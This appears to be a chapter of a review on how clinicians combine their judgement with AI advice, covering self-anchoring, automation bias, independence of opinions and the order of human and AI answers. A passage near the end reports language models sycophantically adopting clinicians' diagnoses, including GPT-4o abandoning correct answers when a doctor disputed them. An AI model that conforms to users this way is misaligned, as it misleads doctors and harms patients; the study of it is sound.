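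Another possibility is that people believe they are better judges than their advisors. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue that this belief alone would not lead people to give good advice more weight than bad advice, which they do. A third possibility is literal anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust too little. Treffenstädt reports that studies comparing the explanations have found more support for the other two. The term "self-anchoring" therefore describes the behaviour, which may have little to do with the mechanisms that made people's estimates follow the number on a wheel of fortune.

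Commitment to a first judgement could also keep a professional from revising it, since people like to appear consistent. The students in the calorie experiments had little reason to care about appearing consistent, because they worked alone at a computer on a neutral subject and the researchers paid them for accuracy. They still discounted the advice, so discounting can occur without much commitment. The experiments don't show how much commitment adds in a hospital, where the first answer may be logged under the doctor's name.

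The effect of the effort needed to reopen a case is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied it. Effort can't be the only reason people keep their first answers, since students kept theirs more than half the time even though revising a calorie estimate takes a few seconds. It may matter much more to a doctor who would have to rewatch a ten-minute video, or who has forty more images to read before lunch.

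The last explanation is that a contradiction threatens the professional's standing. *The Devil's Advocate* reports an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in physical medicine and rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Each doctor worked both with AI input from the start and with input that came after an unaided diagnosis. Late input helped in cases of medium difficulty, which the researchers attribute to reflection, but it could make performance worse in difficult cases. The researchers attribute this to resistance from senior experts, whose credibility depends on deciding for themselves and who had already recorded a diagnosis that the AI could contradict. Early input provoked less resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases.

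The result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Experts have probably thought longest about the difficult videos and collected the most reasons for their judgement, so unequal access to reasons also predicts more resistance there. AI systems may also do worse on difficult cases, which could justify some of the resistance. Thirty doctors is also a small sample for comparisons that depend on difficulty. A better test of the role of standing would vary who can see a revision. If doctors accept more corrections when nobody else will know they changed their minds, standing is part of the problem.

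The explanations imply different remedies. A doctor who lacks the AI's reasons needs to see them, and one who is protecting her reputation needs a way to change her answer without embarrassment. If effort is the obstacle, the software should take her straight back to the relevant part of the image.

### Six medical studies

The largest body of medical evidence on self-anchoring comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who pooled six human-first simulations they ran between 2021 and 2025 with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on 120 MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures in 12 spinal X-rays, and 21 professionals read 20 electrocardiograms. Another 274 took part in three endoscopy studies, with 30 cases in each. All participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6 for both their first and final diagnoses. In five of the six studies,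 the AI was right in 78% or 80% of cases.

When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their answer 72% of the time and changed it 28% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues then used two scores to separate good decisions from bad ones:

automation bias = ln (odds of 100 / odds of 101)

self-anchoring bias = ln (odds of 010 / odds of 011)

The odds of a pattern are the number of cases that show it divided by the number that don't. The first score compares misuse with cases in which the professional resisted wrong advice. The second compares disuse with cases in which she accepted a correction. A score of zero means the two outcomes were equally common, and a positive score means the error was more common.

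| Study | Changed answer on disagreement | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias (95% interval) | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 13% | −2.1 | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.4) | 0.27 |
| Spine X-ray | 44% | −2.0 | −1.3 (−2.3 to −0.3) | 0.39 |
| ECG | 32% | −1.5 | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 0.17 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 30% | −1.6 | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.0) | 0.30 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 26% | −1.7 | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.3) | 0.26 |
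| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 27% | −1.2 | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | 0.35 |
| Pooled | 28% | −1.5 | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.28 |

A pooled self-anchoring score of 0.7 means the odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice were about twice the odds of correcting it. The automation bias score of −1.5 means the odds of yielding to wrong advice were about a fifth of the odds of resisting it. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is the more common and more consequential problem, and that the usual emphasis on over-reliance is misplaced.

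The pooled figures agree in direction, but their exact values are unreliable. The abstract gives an average accuracy gain of 2 percentage points, while the main text gives 3.5. The text puts automation bias at −1.83 and self-anchoring at 0.56, while the table gives −1.50 and 0.70. The text also describes disuse as consistent in every study except the one on spine X-rays. But the intervals in the ECG and bleeding studies include zero, so only three of the six studies clearly show self-anchoring.

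The two scores are also less independent than they look. A doctor who changed her answer at random in 28% of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right, would drop 28% of her right answers when the AI was wrong and keep 72% of her wrong ones when it was right. She would score about −1 for automation bias and +1 for self-anchoring. A general reluctance to switch can therefore be enough to produce low misuse and high disuse. The real professionals did better than this doctor on both scores, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

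Whether participants were too reluctant to change their answers depends on how accurate they were compared with the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is then right in about 63% of their disagreements, by the same calculation as for the workers who predicted students' results. If the doctor cannot tell which disagreements the AI has right, she should adopt its answer every time, and changing 28% of her answers is far too little. But in the ulcerative colitis study the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so keeping one's own answer was a sensible default, although the self-anchoring score still includes every error that doing so caused.

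In the spine study the AI was also less accurate than the average participant, yet the specialists changed their answers most often and gained the most, about 9 percentage points. The knee radiologists changed their answers least often and gained about 1 point. This is consistent with the idea that professionals who are reluctant to change their answers miss out on good advice, although seven specialists reading 12 X-rays is too small a sample to establish much.

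In all six studies, the professionals gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They often kept wrong answers despite good advice, and the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment also rarely revised theirs. But the studies don't show that the professionals would have ended with fewer wrong answers if they had seen the AI's opinion first, since some might have reached the same wrong diagnosis even with the correct one displayed beside the image.

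### A score that counts agreement

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single measure of how well people use a second opinion, and want developers and regulators to adopt it. They call it appropriate reliance:

appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N111↑ + N000↓) / N

N is the total number of cases, and N011 is the number with pattern 011. The upward arrow limits the count to pattern-111 cases in which the professional became more confident, and the downward arrow limits it to pattern-000 cases in which she became less confident. The pooled result was 0.28, which is "poor" on their scale, where 0.6 or above is "excellent".

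The 0.28 is not the share of cases in which professionals handled the AI's advice properly, because the AI contradicted the first opinion in only 27% of cases. For example, a doctor might read 100 cases, disagree with the AI in 27 of them, and make the right final choice in all 27. Those cases give her a score of 0.27. If she and the AI were both right in the other 73 and she had already given the highest confidence rating, those cases add nothing, because her confidence can't rise. Her reliance would then be rated "poor" on the scale even though she made no final errors.

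To reach "excellent", she would need to become more confident in at least 33 of the 73 cases in which the AI agreed with her. A hesitant doctor has more room for that than a confident one, so the score partly measures doctors' initial confidence. Oddly, a doctor also gets credit for becoming less confident when the AI agrees with her wrong diagnosis, even though agreement from a usually reliable source is a reason to become more confident.

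Relative self-reliance, the measure that Casolin and colleagues use, avoids these problems because it leaves out agreements. A hospital could use it with a matching figure for correct advice to tell whether disuse or misuse is the bigger concern.

### How far forecasters move

The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* suggests that self-anchoring varies in strength. Its 69 participants played city managers in an online game for a university course. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice, and forecast again. The researchers had written the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert.

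When participants saw both AI forecasts, the best-fitting weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. These weights are nearly equal, whereas the calorie students kept their own estimate unchanged more than half the time, even after seeing five others. The participants had reason to listen to the AIs because they had no special knowledge of city management, received the correct answer after each of these rounds, and earned three quarters of each round's score from the final forecast. A specialist with twenty years of experience, who may learn the outcome of a case years later or never, has fewer such reasons.

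When participants saw only one source, the size of the effect depended on how the researchers calculated it. For the enterprise AI, fitting one weight to all the rounds gave 0.65, which would mean that people trusted the advice more than themselves. Averaging each person's weight of advice gave 0.38, which looks like ordinary discounting. The fitted weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone moves 65 points towards advice that is 100 points away, and 1 point towards advice that is 10 points away. Her average weight of advice is (0.65 + 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.38. A least-squares fit gives

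(65 × 100 + 1 × 10) / (100² + 10²) ≈ 0.64.

Both figures are correct. The higher one may be more relevant if large disagreements matter most, as they usually do in medicine, and it provides little evidence of self-anchoring in this group.

### The case for suggesting answers first

Some researchers conclude from all this that a computer should make its suggestions before the doctor has any. The argument has four steps:

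1. Doctors form a first hypothesis early, from very little information.
2. That hypothesis then influences which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers.
3. A suggestion that arrives later is one more piece of evidence, and meets the same resistance.
4. A suggestion that arrives before the first hypothesis does not, so this is when the computer should make it.

Research on belief revision supports the claim that early views distort how people weigh later evidence. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite experiments by Ward Edwards from the 1960s in which people updated their opinions far too slowly. He estimated that people needed two to five observations to change an opinion as much as one should have. Egocentric discounting, the tendency to weigh one's own opinion more heavily than advice, is evidence that people also give too little weight to advice that arrives late.

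The final step of this argument is weak. If the doctor's first hypothesis can distort what follows, so can a diagnosis that the computer suggests first. The argument therefore supports early advice only if the computer's first idea is better than the doctor's, or if the computer offers several diagnoses so that none becomes the favourite before she has examined the patient.

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2015) tested the argument by having 297 general practitioners diagnose nine simulated patients online. One group worked unaided. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading why the patient had come, before asking any questions. A third group gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. The early list raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points over unaided work (odds ratio 1.31,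 95% interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late list had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.88 to 1.37).

The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the trial is better evidence that early suggestions help than that late ones fail. The groups also did not differ in how they searched for information. If the early list worked by keeping the doctors' minds open, it changed how they interpreted the answers rather than how many questions they asked.

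Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late in the diagnostic process?* They gave 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians 16 written cases and access to Isabel, a program that takes a patient's findings and returns a list of possible diagnoses. Some used it early, when they knew only the patient's main complaint, and others after reading the full history and examination. Early use added an average of 2.3 diagnoses to their lists, compared with 0.9 for late use. But both raised the likelihood that the list included the correct diagnosis by about the same amount, 7% for early use and 8% for late use.

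These studies used older software that produced lists of diagnoses from typed findings and could not read images or hold a conversation. They also measured different outcomes, and including the correct diagnosis somewhere on a list is easier than giving it as the final answer. But the Isabel study shows a drawback of early advice that the four-step argument leaves out. Someone who consults the program after the examination can enter the rash and the heart murmur, while someone who consults it at the beginning can enter only "fever". The early user gets suggestions before she has a favourite diagnosis, but the program bases them on much less information.

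## Independence: why a disagreement is informative only between separately formed opinions

A second opinion can expose a mistake in the first. If a radiologist and an AI system read an X-ray separately and give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, and someone can look again. If the radiologist has already seen the AI's answer and adopted it, a mistake in that answer causes no disagreement, and nobody has a reason to look again.

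### Unseen opinions and unlinked errors

Two opinions are independent when neither party knew the other's answer while forming its own and their errors are not linked. Unlinked errors have a precise meaning. Suppose a radiologist is wrong in 20% of cases and an AI in 10%, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are then wrong in

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02,

or 2% of cases. The opinions themselves should still agree most of the time, because both parties are usually right.

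A hospital can stop the two opinions from influencing each other by withholding each until both are complete, but this doesn't remove shared causes of error. A radiologist and an AI may both miss a fracture because the patient moved and blurred the image. A misleading note from the referring doctor can lead both to the same wrong diagnosis, and an AI trained on radiologists' past reports may miss what those radiologists tend to miss.

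A radiologist might see the AI's score and give it no weight, in which case seeing it wouldn't link her errors to the AI's. But she can't easily prove this to anyone else, or even be sure of it herself, so hiding the score is safer.

### What copying hides

Suppose the radiologist is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI in 90, and their errors are independent. The table compares their separate opinions with what happens if the radiologist adopts the AI's answer in a random half of the cases.

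| Outcome | Separate opinions | Radiologist copies the AI in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 81 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 9 |
| Only the radiologist right | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| **Disagreements** | **26** | **13** |

In the 50 copied cases, both opinions are right in 45 and wrong in 5. The other 50 cases follow the original pattern and include one shared error. Across all 100 cases, disagreements fall from 26 to 13, while shared errors, which produce no disagreement to flag them, rise from 2 to 6.

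The radiologist's own accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, so the copying would look like a success in a study that measured only her final answers. But it lowers the best result the pair could achieve. A colleague who settled every disagreement correctly would reach 98 right answers with separate opinions, but only 94 after the copying. A more realistic colleague, who settled 80% of disagreements correctly, would reach about 93 with separate opinions and 91 after the copying.

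Agreement also becomes less reassuring. When separate opinions agree, they are wrong in 2 of 74 cases (2.7%), but after the copying, they are wrong in 6 of 87 (6.9%). A patient who hears that both a radiologist and an AI found nothing will probably take this as two checks, but in the copied cases only the AI has checked.

The 13 remaining disagreements are as informative as before, since the AI is right in 9 of them, the same 69%. They may be more informative, because a real radiologist is more likely to copy the AI when she is unsure than when she has good grounds for her own reading. The loss comes from the other 13 disagreements, which no longer appear.

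A human-first workflow can preserve all 26 as long as the hospital keeps the initial judgements, even if the radiologist then adopts the AI's answer in half the cases.

### When the errors are linked

Linked errors can have a similar effect even if nobody copies anything. In the next table, the radiologist is still right in 80 cases and the AI in 90, but both are wrong in more cases.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | AI right in | Radiologist right in | Error rate when they agree |
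|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (unlinked) | 26 | 18 (69%) | 8 (31%) | 2.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 (75%) | 5 (25%) | 6.3% |
| 8 | 14 | 12 (86%) | 2 (14%) | 9.3% |
| 10 (the maximum) | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 | 11.1% |

With eight shared errors, agreement is hardly more reliable than the AI alone, which is wrong in 10% of cases. The radiologist should also be more willing to defer to the AI when they disagree, because it is right in 86% of those cases. With ten shared errors, she never corrects the AI. Because the AI is then right whenever she disagrees with it, it is slightly more likely to be wrong when she agrees than it is overall.

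Some link between their errors is almost unavoidable because some cases are harder than others. Suppose the radiologist is right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, while the AI is right in 99% and 81%. If half the cases are hard, their overall accuracies are still 80% and 90%. But the number of shared errors rises from 2 to more than 3 in 100 cases, even if their errors are independent within each group.

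Copying and linked errors both produce fewer disagreements and more shared errors. To tell them apart, a hospital needs a sample of cases with the radiologist's unaided answer, the AI's output and the confirmed diagnosis. If neither saw the other's answer, and both are wrong on the same case more often than the product of their error rates predicts, their errors have a common cause.

### Two readings of the same X-ray

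Professionals who combine their own view with an AI's should allow for this overlap. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists do. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an AI that used only the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

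The radiologists and the AI tended to err in the same direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues looked at patients for whom the reference answer was negative. Among these patients, radiologists who couldn't see the AI's output gave higher probabilities to those the AI also rated higher.

To find out how the radiologists combined the two opinions, the researchers used cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without the AI. They fitted this equation:

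log (final odds) = *d* × log (own odds) + *b* × log (strength of the AI's prediction)

The model writes the Bayesian multiplication of odds as a sum, with a weight on each part. For a perfect reasoner, both weights would be 1, and the strength of the AI's prediction would depend on what the radiologist had already seen in the image. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' own view had a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.26, so a prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 1.8. The model also fitted best when it treated the AI's prediction as entirely separate from the radiologist's own information.

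Giving the AI too little weight would not, on its own, make anyone's decisions worse than having no AI. The radiologist would adjust her opinion in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between her opinion and the AI's is more harmful because it can lead her to adjust in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% chance that the patient has it, while the AI, which has examined the same shadow, estimates 30%. If the AI usually gives about 70% for shadows like this one, its 30% is evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the 30% as separate evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis because it is three times the usual rate, and using the weights above, she raises her estimate to about 67%.

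Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. In cases where ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own would push an estimate the wrong way, AI assistance moved estimates about 4 percentage points further from the reference answers. These were about a fifth of all cases in the earlier version of the paper.

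The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it describes how the radiologists behaved on average rather than what they were thinking. The radiologists may have misunderstood how the AI worked. The five specialists also read the same X-rays as everyone else. If an image misled all of them, the study would count their shared mistake as the right answer, so the true link between human and AI errors may be stronger than the measured one.

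Hiding the AI's prediction until the radiologist has answered may not prevent this mistake. If she records 60% and then sees that the AI also gives 60%, she may think she has new evidence, even though both figures may be based on the same shadow. She needs to know how often the AI is right on images that look suspicious to her, and she can't learn this from its overall accuracy.

### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

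Unlike software that reads only images, a language model can receive the doctor's opinion, because doctors often include their own suspicions when they describe a case to it. That opinion may influence the model in much the same way as an early AI output influences a doctor.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors used it before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors in the AI-second group diagnosed a written case, then pasted the case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis was not always independent.

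The researchers therefore ran a check they had not planned. They took 29 encounters from each group, all based on the same two cases, and compared the AI's output with the diagnoses that AI-second doctors had given before using it. If the AI had worked independently, the overlap should have been similar in both groups. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 14 AI-second encounters (48%) but only 1 AI-first encounter (3%). Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of AI-second encounters and 24% of AI-first ones.

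The researchers matched the groups by case but did not report how they paired each AI-first output with a particular doctor's answers. No AI-second doctor could have influenced an AI-first output, so any pairing that ignored the content of the answers would give a fair estimate of chance overlap. The bigger limitation is that the check used only two cases.

The system also showed doctors a table that attributed each diagnosis to the clinician, the AI or both. If the model had only repeated a doctor's suggestion, the table could attribute that diagnosis to both and make the repetition look like independent confirmation.

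Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They gave 21 variants of eight language models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a clinician's diagnoses and recommended next steps, and told the models to do their own analysis both times. The share of runs in which the model's list included at least three of an expert clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When they ran the cases from the earlier trial through GPT-4o, the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. These tests compare the same case with and without the clinician's input, so they don't depend on how anyone paired separate encounters.

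The effect on accuracy depended on whether the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis. When it did, the models included that diagnosis more often than when they worked alone, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain may come from repeating the clinician's list. When it did not, the models included the correct diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The decline was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models now have successors, so the average matters less than the large differences between models.

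Lopez and colleagues call this effect content steering and distinguish it from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user regardless of who is right. A sycophantic model might call a doctor's diagnosis excellent. With content steering, her diagnosis appears in what looks like the model's own analysis, perhaps without any mention of her. This is harder to notice because the output doesn't show which parts came from her and which the model would have produced without her input.

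The researchers also tested what happens when a doctor disputes a model's answer. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in 100% of the cases where it had started out wrong, and to a plausible but incorrect one in 97% of the cases where it had started out right. A doctor learns almost nothing from persuading such a model, because it would almost certainly have given way whether she was right or wrong. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave way in about 27% of cases when the doctor was right and 6% or 7% when she was wrong. Persuading one of these models was therefore some evidence that the doctor was right, although they also rejected many good corrections.

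Everett and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may come from training that rewards models for responses people prefer, since people may prefer agreement. An AI that copies the professional can do more damage than a professional who copies the AI. In the example above, shared errors rose to 6 when the radiologist copied the AI in half the cases. If the AI instead copied the radiologist in half the cases, there would be 11 shared errors, because she makes more mistakes than it does. The AI's accuracy would also fall from 90% to 85%.

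### Running the model before it sees the answer

The remedy is to run the model on the case before it sees the doctor's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that readily conform, and call it a "model-first" workflow. The name refers to when the model does its work. The doctor doesn't have to see the result first. The software can:

1. send the case to the model without the doctor's opinion and save the answer;
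2. have the doctor record her initial judgement without seeing that answer;
3. show the two answers together;
4. let the doctor discuss them with the model, while keeping both originals.

Neither opinion then influences the other, even though the doctor judges first. Forensic laboratories use related methods to shield examiners from one another's conclusions.

Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answer is a weaker safeguard than withholding it. The model in Everett's trial was told to do this, and the doctor's answers still appeared to influence it. A language model produces its response from all the text it receives, so withholding the answer is the only sure way to prevent that influence.

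Lopez and colleagues tried other fixes for cases where the model does see the doctor's view. When they added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, the three models they tested recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the models repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions on average, down from 32.1%, but GPT-4o still repeated 29.6%. Twenty runs of one model are not independent opinions, because they share the errors that the model makes consistently. A majority vote removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

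Withholding a doctor's diagnosis from a model doesn't make the model's opinion fully independent if it relies on her description of the case. Suppose she suspects pneumonia, describes the patient's cough in detail and leaves out a swollen leg that would suggest a blood clot. Her suspicion has then shaped what the model reads. Medical records cause the same problem when they contain an earlier doctor's opinion. Raw images, test results and the patient's own account of the symptoms give the model a better chance of finding something the doctor missed.

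### Disagreement between peers

The professional still has to decide what to do when two independent opinions differ. Philosophers have debated a similar question about "epistemic peers", people who are equally well placed to judge a matter. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill. They have been equally reliable in the past, and each works out the shares in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, and that neither has good reason to favour their own figure.

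In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen argues that people deciding how much weight to give someone who disagrees with them should set aside the reasoning behind their own disputed answer. He calls this the independence principle. Under it, the first friend can't argue that because the answer is $43, the other must have made a mistake. Likewise, a radiologist can't dismiss an AI's alert just because she sees no fracture. She needs some other reason to distrust it, such as a record of false alarms on images from that scanner.

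The principle uses "independence" to describe how a person assesses the other party, whereas the rest of this section uses it to mean that the two opinions don't have common causes of error. Both kinds of independence matter, as a rule from Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) shows. Elga argues that a person in a disagreement should think she is as likely to be right as she would have thought if she had considered such a disagreement before thinking about the case. A radiologist with the figures above would have said that the AI is right in 69% of its disagreements with her, so she should give it a 69% chance of being right when they disagree. If she and the AI shared eight errors in every 100 cases, the figure would be 86%.

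Her careful study of the image doesn't justify a higher figure, because she also studied the images in the cases she got wrong. But the circumstances of the disagreement can matter. If records show that she is usually right when she is very confident and the AI's score is close to its threshold, she can use her rate for disagreements of that kind.

Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that rules like this give too little weight to the original evidence. If one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, they are not in equal positions, even if they have equally good past records. Kelly also argues that averaging two bad judgements doesn't produce a reasonable one. Suppose an X-ray supports a 30% probability of disease, but a radiologist carelessly says 80% and an AI says 90%. If she gives both opinions equal weight, she arrives at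 about 85%, which the image doesn't justify. In Kelly's view, a person's belief should depend on the original evidence as well as on what others believe about it.

Kelly is right that the image is still evidence after a disagreement. But his view is hard to apply at work, because a radiologist who has misread an image usually feels much like one who has read it correctly. If both may trust their own reading, both will keep their answers. The professionals in Cabitza's studies already kept wrong answers about twice as often as they accepted corrections, so many of them don't need more encouragement to trust themselves. Elga's rule is the better guide to how often a professional should give way. Kelly's objection is a good reason to look at the image again before giving way, since a second look may reveal something that neither the professional nor the AI had taken into account.

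The independence principle also has to let people reject absurd answers. Christensen considers a version of the restaurant case in which one friend calculates a share larger than the whole bill. He argues that the other friend may reject that figure, partly because she knows that she is being sincere and can't be as sure that her friend is. A radiologist can likewise dismiss an AI's report of a wrist fracture on a chest X-ray without having to trust her own reading of a subtle shadow.

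By some philosophers' definition, an AI is a doctor's peer only if it has the same evidence and similar intellectual virtues, such as care and fairness. The AI in Agarwal's experiment was not a peer by this standard, because it saw only the X-ray. Radiologists who also saw the patient's symptoms and test results made better estimates than those who didn't. Having that information gives a doctor a reason, independent of her disputed reading of the image, to discount the AI's opinion.

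Elga's definition requires only that each party be equally likely to be right when they disagree. An AI can meet it without having beliefs or virtues, just as one thermometer can be as reliable as another. But it may meet the definition with one doctor and not another, or on some cases and not others. The AI in Agarwal's study was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but when its prediction was uncertain, the radiologists as a group did better. The AI could therefore deserve more trust than a radiologist on some X-rays and less on others.

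## Which order gives better decisions

People may anchor on the AI's output if they see it first, or on their own judgement if they see the output later. Researchers have compared the two orders to find out which effect matters more. The results of eight such studies are mixed. Some favour the human-first workflow, some favour the AI-first one, and several found no clear difference.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparisons. In a fair test, both groups would get the same advice and look at each case equally often, and the researchers would compare their final answers. Few of the experiments do all of this. Much of the rest of the disagreement probably comes from how accurate the AI was compared with the people it advised, and a short formula can show why.

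### Evidence for answering first

The best support for the human-first workflow comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues. Physicians talked through their reasoning as they diagnosed patients under three conditions: with AI advice after an initial diagnosis, with the advice alongside the clinical information, and with no AI. Timing affected both accuracy and calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Physicians did best when the advice came after their own diagnosis and worst without AI.

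Yin and colleagues attribute this to physicians working through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaging more actively with the AI's reasons. Physicians who had already made a diagnosis were better at telling right advice from wrong. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their diagnosis, which is surprising because self-anchoring should have made them resist it.

The abstract ranks the three conditions but doesn't give the size of the differences, which a hospital would need to decide whether to change its workflow. Thinking aloud may also have helped, because a physician who has just explained her diagnosis has her reasons ready to compare with the AI's, while a doctor working silently through a long list of patients may not. The journal's manuscript number dates from 2022, so the AI probably dates from 2022 or earlier.

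An experiment by Green and Chen in 2019 also found an advantage in answering first, though a smaller one. People estimated the chance that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy was highest when people gave their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato with a similar set-up found no difference between the orders.

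Agudo and colleagues tested 150 people in Spain, who each judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a verdict with the rating hidden. The other group gave a verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it.

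In the third case, 66.2% of the human-first group gave the right verdict before seeing the AI's wrong advice, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group, who had already seen it. This comparison shows that wrong advice does harm, but not whether judging first leads to better decisions. When the AI was right, 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of the human-first group, who had not yet had any help.

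A better comparison uses the answers each group gave while the wrong rating was on the screen. In the human-first group, 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% in the AI-first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). Seeing the wrong rating therefore removed most of the human-first group's advantage, but it left more of them undecided than persuaded. Only 10 of the 74 accepted the AI's verdict and 32 were right, so the other 32 must have chosen the remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt.

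In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues had 260 people rate the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 among people who had. This again compares judgements made before advice with judgements made after it.

### Evidence for early advice

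*Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest result in the other direction, and one of the oldest. Three radiologists rated each of 500 breast ultrasound cases without the software, then rated it again after seeing the software's score. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start. The researchers call this second arrangement an "independent" read, although it is an AI-first workflow.

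The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The radiologists averaged 0.75 alone, 0.78 with late advice and 0.82 with early advice. The software alone scored 0.86.

All three radiologists did significantly better with early advice than alone, but none did with late advice. These results compare each workflow with unaided reading, not with the other workflow. The AI-first session also always came second, when the radiologists had already seen the lesions and had more practice with the software. Koios Medical, which sells this kind of software, is among the authors' affiliations.

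Early advice also made the radiologists' ratings more alike. In the AI-first session, the radiologists agreed with one another more closely than each of them, when unaided, agreed with her own unaided ratings from four weeks earlier. They had probably all moved towards the same score. This made them more accurate, because the score was good, but made their opinions less independent.

Barinov and colleagues note that earlier research on software for detecting suspicious spots had found little difference between the orders, and they suggest that the task explains this. A radiologist looking for lesions can add the software's marks to her own in either order and end up with much the same list. But when she is deciding whether one lesion is cancer, she has to settle on a single answer even if her opinion and the software's differ, so having already committed to one of them matters more.

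The experiment with veterinary radiologists found a smaller advantage for early advice. Fogliato and colleagues assigned 11 radiologists to an AI-first workflow and 8 to a human-first one. All 19 checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. When the software, an ensemble of eight neural networks, flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists also reported it 71% of the time and the human-first radiologists 65% of the time. After seeing the software's output, the human-first group revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they and the software had disagreed.

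The software flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that threshold gives an estimate of the flag's effect. For unflagged findings with 55% to 59% confidence, the AI-first group reported 20% and the human-first group reported 25%. For flagged findings with 60% to 65% confidence, the AI-first group reported 48% and the human-first group reported 40%. The human-first radiologists hardly ever revised their judgements, so their rise of 15 percentage points probably reflects real differences between the findings above and below the threshold. The AI-first group's rise was 28 points, and the additional 13 points are a rough measure of how much an early flag added.

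The extra agreement had little effect on accuracy, which was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the human-first group, compared with 94% for the software. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The share of reported findings that were actually present is more useful, and it was 42% in the AI-first group and 39% in the human-first group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

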